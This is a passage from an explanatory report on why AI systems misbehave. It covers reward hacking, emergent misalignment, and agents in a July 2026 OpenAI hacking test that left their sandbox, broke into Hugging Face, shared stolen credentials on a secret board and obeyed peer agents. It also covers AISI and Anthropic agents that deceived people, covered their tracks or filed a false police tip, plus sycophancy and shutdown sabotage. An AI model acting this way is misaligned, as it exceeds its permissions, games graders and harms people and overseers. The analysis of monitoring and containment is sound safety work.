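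Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on the documents about cheating alone, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this effect in its own model. The effect suggests that some of the misalignment in such experiments may come from text about cheating rather than from rewards for cheating.

Inoculation prompting had unclear results when Golechha and colleagues tested it on Olmo 7B. They trained the model under six versions of the prompt, ranging from requests to cheat to requests not to, and it learned to cheat under all of them. The prompts had some effect on misalignment, but the pattern was less clear than in Anthropic's results, and the highest misalignment rates on two of the tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. The experiment used one small model and one setting of the training algorithm, which the team later found was not the best for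 producing misalignment. The result is weak evidence against inoculation prompting, but it is a good reason not to treat 75% to 90% as a general figure.

They also repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment on a small scale. Training Olmo 32B on insecure code raised its average misalignment by about 4 points but hardly changed its answers to the original questions.

To explain why the effect is weaker in open models, Golechha and colleagues suggest that three simple cheats are easy to memorise, so a model can learn them without learning anything more general about cheating. They also suspect that weaker models associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have too little sense of their own identity for the bad behaviour to affect it. Many open models struggle to give their own name. The team had not tested any of these ideas.

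### Trouble for both accounts

In Anthropic's experiment, a model worked against its developers on a task where sabotage earned it no reward. The model had no correct program to escape from, although the result could be cited as an example of escape. The sabotage emerged during training, and a line of text in the training prompt removed most of it, which would be surprising if the model had been rebelling.

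The training account has a different problem, which is that it would fit the opposite result equally well. It can explain the sabotage as generalising from the cheating, but if Anthropic's model had cheated on coding tests and behaved perfectly everywhere else, we would say the habit had stayed narrow. Anyone who knew how the circling boat earned points could work out which behaviour training would favour, but knowing every reward in the emergent misalignment run would not be enough to predict the sabotage, because it also depended on what the model had already learned about the sort of assistant that cheats.

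Reward-seeking does not explain much here either, because Betley and colleagues' training used no rewards, and an answer about enslaving humans is not an obvious way to get a high score from a grader. "It only did what it was trained to do" is therefore true of these cases only in the sense that training caused the behaviour, which is the least informative sense for an engineer.

### Tracing a failure to its source

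It is more useful to ask whether a failure came from the specification, the learning or the execution, and there is a sensible order for checking them.

Execution is the first thing to check because it takes the least work. An engineer can replay the logs to see whether the surrounding software gave the model the right input and correctly carried out the model's output. If it did not, as with the booking sent for the wrong day, a programmer can fix the code without anyone needing to debate the training.

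If the software worked, the next step is to use the training grader to score both the behaviour that occurred and the behaviour the designers wanted in the same situation. If the unwanted behaviour scores as well or better, the specification is at fault. If the wanted behaviour scores better, the grader ranked the two correctly in this case and the fault is in the learning.

Learning takes the most work to investigate. Engineers can check whether training ever included situations in which the wanted and unwanted habits scored differently. The ordinary coin levels included none. Engineers can also find out when the behaviour appeared by testing saved versions of the model from different points in the run. In Anthropic's study, the misalignment appeared at the same time as the cheating. Retraining with one thing changed, such as the wording of the prompt, then gave much stronger evidence that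 the two were connected.

| Failure | Did the software work? | Which behaviour does the training grader favour? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A booking goes out for the wrong day | No | Not needed | Execution |
| The boat circles in the lagoon | Yes | The unwanted one | Specification |
| The agent runs past the coin | Yes | The wanted one | Learning |
| A model that learned to cheat sabotages safety research | Yes | Neither, since the coding tests did not cover it | Learning, after a fault in the specification |

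The coding tests gave full reward for cheating, and the cheating then generalised into sabotage. Developers could intervene at either point, by repairing the tests or by changing what the model learns from cheating on them.

A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for these checks. In some of the AISI team's runs, the model worked through the problem honestly in its reasoning and then submitted an answer that cheated. This seemed to happen more often when training included the common penalty for drifting from the starting model.

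Outsiders rarely have the logs, the grader and the saved versions, and the study of o3 was possible because OpenAI took part. Open models make such studies easier. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had used Ai2's published training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes.

Deleting suspicious examples to confirm such a trace can mislead. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned by imitating another model's answers. It had picked up a tendency to get confused about the date and, in a highly contrived test, to resort to blackmail. For both habits, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the habit, but dropping the prompts from training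 did not. An engineer who deletes the suspicious examples and sees no change therefore can't conclude that they were irrelevant, because the remaining answers may carry the same habit in a form that nobody can recognise yet.

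## A hard case: the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

The best case for the escape frame is an incident in which AI agents did get out of a test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents have to attack vulnerable software and bring back a hidden string of characters called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took login credentials and some private data. Agents running on an unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement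 on 21 July.

No person had directed the attack. OpenAI could use its own logs, grader and training records to explain it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report, lists four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and taking on one another's goals.

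### Cheating that earned reward

When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent used a flaw in this set-up to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it briefly considered whether this was allowed, then moved on, writing "We just need solve. Fine."

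In another training task described in OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no button for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser had far more power over the machine than anyone had intended. It used that power to change the time, and training rewarded this too.

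Both graders checked only the result, not how the agent got it, so each reward made that kind of probing more likely. OpenAI used automated monitors to review the models' written reasoning from past training and found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The training account would predict this, but OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July. A habit that grows during training could have more than one cause. A stronger test would be to repair the faulty tasks, retrain the model and see whether the probing still increased.

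Fixing the tasks is not simple, because OpenAI sometimes wants its agents to find hidden shortcuts. Training can discourage the bad shortcuts only if the grader can distinguish them from the good ones.

### Tasks with no safe way to stop

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The test's creators had suspected that some tasks were impossible. During the incident, the agents exchanged tips on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

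An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task, since (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. The agents rarely gave up. Those with harder tasks and more reasoning were more likely to join the message board and the attack. This may be partly because agents that work for longer have more chances to find the board.

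Training had also accidentally included impossible tasks. On 8 May, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. It tried for a long time to get access, failed, and happened to leave a file on a shared service in the process. Four days later, another agent was missing a file for its own task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" This was the first post on what became the message board.

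A person given an impossible task can say so and stop, but the agents had no such option, or at least none that training had taught them to use. Their incentive to keep trying resembles the incentive for confident guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, which suggests that its earlier training did not do this enough.

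### Notes from other agents

OpenAI trains its models to work in groups. An agent can start several helpers, divide the work among them and exchange messages through an official tool. The ExploitGym agents had separate tasks and no such tool, and OpenAI intended them to work alone.

OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating carried over from training with the tool. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note on a shared service, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and began using the same service to communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Over the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

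Heavy use by the agents crashed the service, and the original message board disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July. The research model had trained while that board existed, and on 8 July its agents made a new one.

The board also changed what some agents were trying to do. One wrote that its task had been an exploit challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Another agent hesitated before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." A second agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one took it as permission: "GO authorization arrived!"

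*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined because they thought their help would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. In Vaid's experiments, agents similarly cheated much more often after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Messages from other agents and instructions from OpenAI both reach the model as input text, so it has to learn whom to trust.

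### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that this was intentional. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts (standing instructions in plain English) and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the harness carries them out.

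After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the sparser prompts that researchers use. In METR's experiments on o3, by contrast, asking the model not to cheat made little difference. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so its result does not show how much the prompt alone reduced the rate.

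The figure also needs some caution because OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and says that the rate "can" fall this far, not that it does on average. OpenAI also names the ChatGPT harness in one part of the technical report and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

Even if the figure is right, a 100-fold reduction would still leave some attackers. If 1,000 out of 10,000 agents would have attacked another company under the research set-up, about 10 would under the production set-up. The damage might not fall 100-fold either, because in this incident one agent's discovery quickly became available to the others.

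OpenAI was not running the monitors that read its models' written reasoning on these tests either. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

People had also seen some of the warning signs. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the crash in early July, the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents started the new message board the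 next day.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies cover training, containment and its own procedures.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating | More graders that assess how an agent completed a task, as well as whether it did |
| Agents would not give up | Rewards for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
| Agents followed instructions from other agents | Training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
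| Agents drifted away from their tasks | Long training exercises in which models have to stay within their task and permissions |
| The sandbox had a way out | Stronger isolation of each workload, with two separate layers of network controls |
| Nobody was watching the tests | Monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Early warnings did not reach the right people | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run |

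For the most serious alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

The new graders are the most direct response to the cheating, but they are still proxies. For example, a grader that rewards an agent for stopping on impossible tasks could also reward it for calling a difficult task impossible. The agent would then give up too easily, which would be much less dangerous but still not what OpenAI wanted.

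### What the escape frame gets right and wrong

The agents did escape from their sandbox, and their break-in was rogue in the sense that nobody had authorised it. OpenAI's stronger sandboxes make sense whatever caused the behaviour, and someone who believed the agents had escaped their programming would recommend them too.

The phrase "escaped its programming" works much less well as an explanation of why the agents attacked the barrier. The model contained no program that required it to stay in its sandbox, and training had sometimes rewarded it for probing and cheating. The safeguards in OpenAI's products might have prevented most of the attacks, but OpenAI had not applied them to this test, so the agents did not have to escape them.

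It is also hard to find a moment when well-behaved agents turned bad, because the habits behind the attack on Hugging Face appeared well before it. Agents were leaving notes for one another in May and had obtained unintended internet access by the end of that month.

The claim that the departure began in the system is better supported. OpenAI's staff had missed warnings, set impossible tasks and rewarded cheating, but they had not planned any of the attack. The agents found the security flaws, set up the message board and divided the work. Someone who knew every reward in the training run might have predicted some cheating, but probably not a group of agents exchanging stolen credentials. Training and test design explain where the agents' tendencies came from, but the messages they happened to send each other also affected how they acted on those tendencies.

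### Did they do as they were told?

The opposite slogan, taken literally, is hard to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, but a company can rewrite them, so an outsider cannot compare the agents' actions with their exact instructions.

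The agents' reasoning suggests that they distinguished between their exercise and a real company's systems. One described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution" and continued anyway. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but this is hard to read as a misunderstanding of the task.

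Other agents refused. After reading that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's machines, one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's training presumably helped produce these refusals, so "it did what it was trained to do" describes the refusals as well as it describes the attack.

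The attack also gained the agents nothing. OpenAI said in July that the agents had been "hyperfocused" on finding ExploitGym solutions and had broken into Hugging Face to get them. By August it had found that most of the agents already had their flags, because they had worked out how the test generated flags. They kept going because the test's published paper and code had led them to believe that the grader also checked whether an agent had found its flag in the intended way.

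OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. The table compares the two graders for an agent with an impossible task, assuming the agent earns nothing for giving up.

| What the agent does | OpenAI's actual grader | The grader the agents imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up and says so | Fail | Fail |
| Submits a flag it obtained by cheating | Pass | Fail |
| Attacks Hugging Face, then submits the same flag | Pass | Pass, but only if the attack turned up a way to satisfy the second check |

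Under the actual grader, cheating scored higher than working honestly, which is a fault in the specification. But attacking Hugging Face scored no better than submitting the flag straight away, so the attack is explained by the scoring rule the agents imagined rather than the real one. Højmark and colleagues had found that late versions of o3 adapted their behaviour to what they believed a grader would reward, and the ExploitGym agents seem to have done the same based on a false belief.

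OpenAI also found that agents sometimes tried to alter the record of their work to hide the cheating from the grader. These attempts did not affect the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors used, and OpenAI saw little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. This is further evidence that many of them were concerned with the score.

Score-seeking does not account for everything, though. One agent considered looking into a problem for a peer and noted that "our task doesn't benefit", but that the group might. That reasoning fits OpenAI's explanation about collaborative training better than it fits an agent pursuing its own score.

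### Similar behaviour without an escape

Two other organisations reported related behaviour that summer and autumn. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise from July 2026. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) in October, after its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), assessed four more serious incidents.

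| Case | Did the agents have internet access? | Did they break out of a sandbox? | What had people told them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Not directly | Yes | OpenAI has not published the prompt |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Yes, deliberately | No | Nothing specific against deceiving people |
| Anthropic's four earlier incidents | Yes, by mistake | No | That they were in a simulation without internet access |
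| Anthropic's false police tip | Yes | No | Not to log in or buy anything, among other limits, but nothing about forms |

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these came from nine of the model's 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent created the false identities described earlier to get malicious code into a public software project. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

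AISI stressed that this was "not a case of a model escaping". It had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. The agents' treatment of real people was still arguably worse than anything in the Hugging Face case. If AISI had blocked internet access and an agent had got around the block, newspapers would have reported an escape, but the agents' tendency to deceive people would have been the same.

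Some of the causes match OpenAI's findings. AISI had misconfigured the prompt in several runs, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. Agents also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents used the accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. Impossible tasks may make this behaviour more likely, but in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

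AISI concluded that an explicit rule against such conduct might have helped, and admitted that it had not thought models with alignment training needed one. It is now adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", though the comparison fits less well with the models cleaning up the evidence afterwards.

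AISI could not establish when its agents knew that they were dealing with real people, which matters because an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may only be playing along. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic later edited a transcript from these incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so the false instruction does not fully excuse the attacks. Anthropic also reports that the models never left the exercises they had been given, and that they sometimes tried to stop.

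The October cases were milder. Anthropic describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, got around limits on what they could download, reached data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. When it reached a page about the murder, it sent in a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic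 as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

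## Where people expect a fix, and where fixes have worked

People who picture an AI system as a long list of instructions will probably expect someone to fix it by finding the bad instruction. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked Americans what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses the results.

| What people think the chatbot is doing | Share |
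|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

The right answer is guessing the next words, and regular users of AI did no better, with 27% choosing it. The database answer has some basis, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, but the model itself contains no list of answers that a person could correct.

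The 21% who chose the script come closest to the first premise of the escape frame, that a program specified the right behaviour. They may look for a fault in the script when a system fails, but that is only a guess, since the question was about ordinary answers, not failures.

People's confidence that they understand AI is a poor guide to how much they know about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Of the respondents, 59% said they understood how AI works, but the average score on 12 statements about it was 48%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood it, but their average score was 49%.

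*Where Information Comes From*, a study from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, draws on interviews in the United States and India. The interviewees also had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work, so they fell back on human verbs such as "thinking" and "reading".

People can use those verbs without believing in a rebellious machine. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a US poll from September 2025, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it does not and the rest were unsure. The poll had only 353 respondents and a margin of error of 6.8 points, so the two groups could be nearly equal.

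### What people want done

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, also from September 2026, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents, even though the summer's stories about rogue agents were still recent.

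Large majorities want someone to be able to stop a dangerous system, and they want many other things too. The figures below come from Quinnipiac, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, and Gallup.

| Measure | In favour | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters |
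| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults |
| Independent review before release | 89% | Verasight, 1,690 US adults |
| Federal power to block a risky system | 80% | Verasight, 1,690 US adults |
| Safety tests by independent experts | 72% | Gallup, US adults |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters |

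*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

The off-switch figure probably overstates support somewhat. The AI Policy Institute, a policy group, ran the poll itself and asked people whether they agreed with a statement that didn't mention any drawbacks or how the switch would work. Few people would reject an off switch described that way. The questions about company responsibility were harder because respondents had to choose between two policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards for companies to a policy that left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, by 78% to 8%.

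None of these poll questions includes changing the training as a possible answer. Testing comes closest, but it only finds faults, and someone then has to decide what to repair. So we can't tell from the polls whether people would choose containment over better training if they knew about both.

Knowing more about AI might change what people ask for. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), people with high knowledge scores called more strongly for heavy regulation, while low scorers were more likely to rely on AI companies for guidance. Respondents who merely claimed expertise had views much like the low scorers'. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its survey shows only a correlation. People who already distrust AI may read more about it.

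### Does the wording move the blame?

Critics of the word "rogue" think it shifts blame from companies to machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, raises the same concern about phrases like "the AI decided". The law assigns responsibility to people and organisations, so a sentence with the AI as its subject may draw attention away from those who can be held responsible. Researchers have tested several versions of this claim.

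In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500, and its publicity credited the work to an algorithm. Epstein, Levine and colleagues ran an early test in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They gave people an account of how such a picture is made, which described the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist in its own right.

People who read the "agent" account gave less responsibility to the human artist and more to both the AI and the technologist who created the learning algorithm. By our conversion of the published test statistics, each shift was between 0.3 and 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate.

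If the same happened with AI failures, talk of rogue agents would protect customers more than developers. Heidy Khlaaf's complaint is nearly the opposite, that such talk absolves OpenAI. But the experiment was very different from a cyberattack, and its participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The "agent" account also changed both what the AI did and the words used to describe it, and Epstein and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the two. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so there was no separate customer to protect.

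*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a later study of harmful decisions by algorithms, found that how much people blamed developers depended on how much control they thought the developers had over the AI's decision through its programming. People's beliefs about how the system works may therefore matter as much as the words used for it in a headline.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with participants in the UK and the US. They read stories in which a user and an AI both contribute to hacking bank accounts. One experiment had three versions, each with just over 50 readers, who rated blame from 0 to 100.

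| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides to seek power and chooses hacking | 73 | 49 |

How much readers blamed the AI changed a lot when the AI, rather than the user, chose the method, but hardly changed when the AI was also given a goal of its own. Readers blamed it about equally in that last version, which is a story of rebellion, and in the middle one, which is much closer to specification gaming.

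Another experiment added a developer who had skipped the safety evaluations. Readers rated the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. People seem willing to hold a company responsible for what an apparently independent AI does if the story mentions what the company neglected, which a short news item may not do.

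When Carro and Lagnado described the AI more technically, as a language model that plans and a tool that acts, average blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. The two groups compared were recruited separately. The researchers suggest that readers spread responsibility over however many parts they see. If so, a training account that lists enough graders, prompts and harnesses could also dilute blame.

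These experiments mostly changed what the AI did, but *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) changed only the wording. The researchers edited real articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions, one that described the AI in human-like terms and one that used plain terms. For example, one human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, 718 Americans ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions on other topics such as losing control of AI. Another 97 people read unedited articles warning of catastrophe.

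The human-like wording had little or no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no difference" on 12 of 13 measures, including all three measures of responsibility. The articles about catastrophe did make readers think worse of AI's effect on society and trust safety tests less. For trust in tests, the data were about 37 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they had not. But the articles did not noticeably change how much responsibility readers assigned to users or developers.

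Hou and colleagues point out that one reading session is weak evidence about the effect of years of headlines. Their edits were also mild compared with "went rogue". In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) used stronger descriptions in four experiments with 2,702 participants. Describing an AI as autonomous made people see AI as more threatening but had no effect on the policies they supported.

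No published experiment seems to have tested the phrase "escaped its programming" itself, so the idea that it leads people to blame companies less is only plausible. Existing results suggest that the phrase should have little immediate effect as colourful wording. But it also claims that the system had correct instructions and left them behind, and in existing experiments, changing the facts of a story moved blame a great deal. A direct test would be cheap. Two groups could read the same account of the Hugging Face break-in, one under a headline about agents escaping their programming and the other under a headline about training that rewarded cheating, and then say who should pay and what should change.

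### Places for a fix

Engineers have more to choose from than an off switch. Each place for a fix reaches some kinds of failure and misses others.

| Place | Failures it can reach | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The grader or reward | Specification gaming | A wrong goal that earned full reward under a correct grader |
| The range of training situations | Goal misgeneralization | A strategy that scores well everywhere, such as pleasing the grader |
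| Later safety training | Broad bad behaviour, including emergent misalignment, in the situations it covers | The same behaviour in situations it leaves out |
| Instructions at use | Behaviour the model can already avoid when asked | Habits that training has reinforced more strongly than obedience |
| Permissions and isolation | Forbidden actions, whatever their cause | Harmful words, and misuse of access the system is supposed to have |
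| Shutdown | Continuing harm, once somebody notices it | Harm already done, and the same habit in the next model |

Correcting the grader is the only one of these that removes the reason for specification gaming. But a reward affects a model only through training, so correcting the grader doesn't change a finished model until it is trained further. In the worked example, the invented boat circled 76% of the time after five adjustments. If the designers then cut the reward for circling from 12 to 8, it would take four more adjustments under the same formula to bring circling down to about 11%.

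That boat had not been circling for long. A boat that already circled 99.9% of the time would need about 250 adjustments to get back to even odds, because it would almost never try finishing and so would have little to learn from. Real training is far more complicated, but the toy case gives one reason habits are easier to prevent than to remove.

A perfect grader would not have helped the coin agent. Moving the coin in a few training levels did help, but the designers had to know to vary its position.

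Safety training after the main reinforcement learning can suppress bad habits even when nobody knows where they came from, but it can fail in situations it doesn't cover. After safety training, Anthropic's cheating model stopped misbehaving in chat but continued to as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was solved. Developers can also reword the prompt during training, which in Anthropic's experiment stopped much of the cheating from spreading into worse behaviour.

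Instructions are the quickest thing to change, because they take effect in the next conversation, but their effects are the least predictable. Asking o3 not to cheat barely helped, while OpenAI's production prompt and harness together could cut attacks more than 100-fold. An instruction is worth trying first, but the behaviour has to be measured again to find out whether it works.

Permissions and isolation work even on a model nobody understands. A rule that blocks all traffic to outside servers works equally well whether an agent learned to cheat or misread its task. But it does not prevent harm done through permitted access. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip through a public web form it was free to use, and the agents in AISI's exercise invented their false identities using an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them.

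The AI Policy Institute describes several kinds of "off switch": controls on the specialised chips that AI needs, controls on the running model such as withdrawing customers' access, and physical controls such as cutting the power or the network. It considers reliable shutdown an open problem and cites tests in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down, which is a good reason not to make the switch depend on the model's cooperation. Cutting the power works without that cooperation, but it requires knowing where the model is running, and nobody can recall the copies of an open model that other people have downloaded.

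### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had to use several of these remedies within a few days in spring 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

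OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its chatbot on several weighted reward signals at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

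As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one when the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points of weight would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would put the flattering reply ahead. This matches OpenAI's account that each part of the update had looked beneficial when tested individually. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. OpenAI did not report retraining the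 model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious way to check the explanation.

Before launch, the new version scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' preferences between answers, which measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

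OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave no figures for how much either step reduced the flattery.

The rollback worked because an acceptable older version existed. OpenAI could undo the update without knowing which part was at fault, though this presumably undid the useful parts as well. The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". OpenAI then had to look at what it was rewarding and what it was failing to test, whereas an engineer with an ordinary bug would look for the faulty line.

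The company said it would adjust its training to reduce flattery and add tests for flattery to its launch process. It also promised to let problems with a model's personality or honesty block a launch even when the trial data look good, to give more weight to expert testers' opinions, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. It did not promise to stop using feedback from users, which is useful despite its faults.

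The escape frame is of very little use here. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. But the Model Spec was not a program that GPT-4o ran, and its training rewards evidently influenced it more. OpenAI similarly concluded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own". A sandbox could not have helped either, because the model was only talking to its users, as it was meant to.

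### Containment whatever the cause

On the first day of an emergency, people need to contain a dangerous system whether it rebelled or did what training had rewarded, because retraining is slow and may not work. OpenAI dealt with the flattery by changing a prompt and restoring an old version, both before it had a full explanation. After the Hugging Face break-in, it strengthened isolation and monitoring as well as changing its training.

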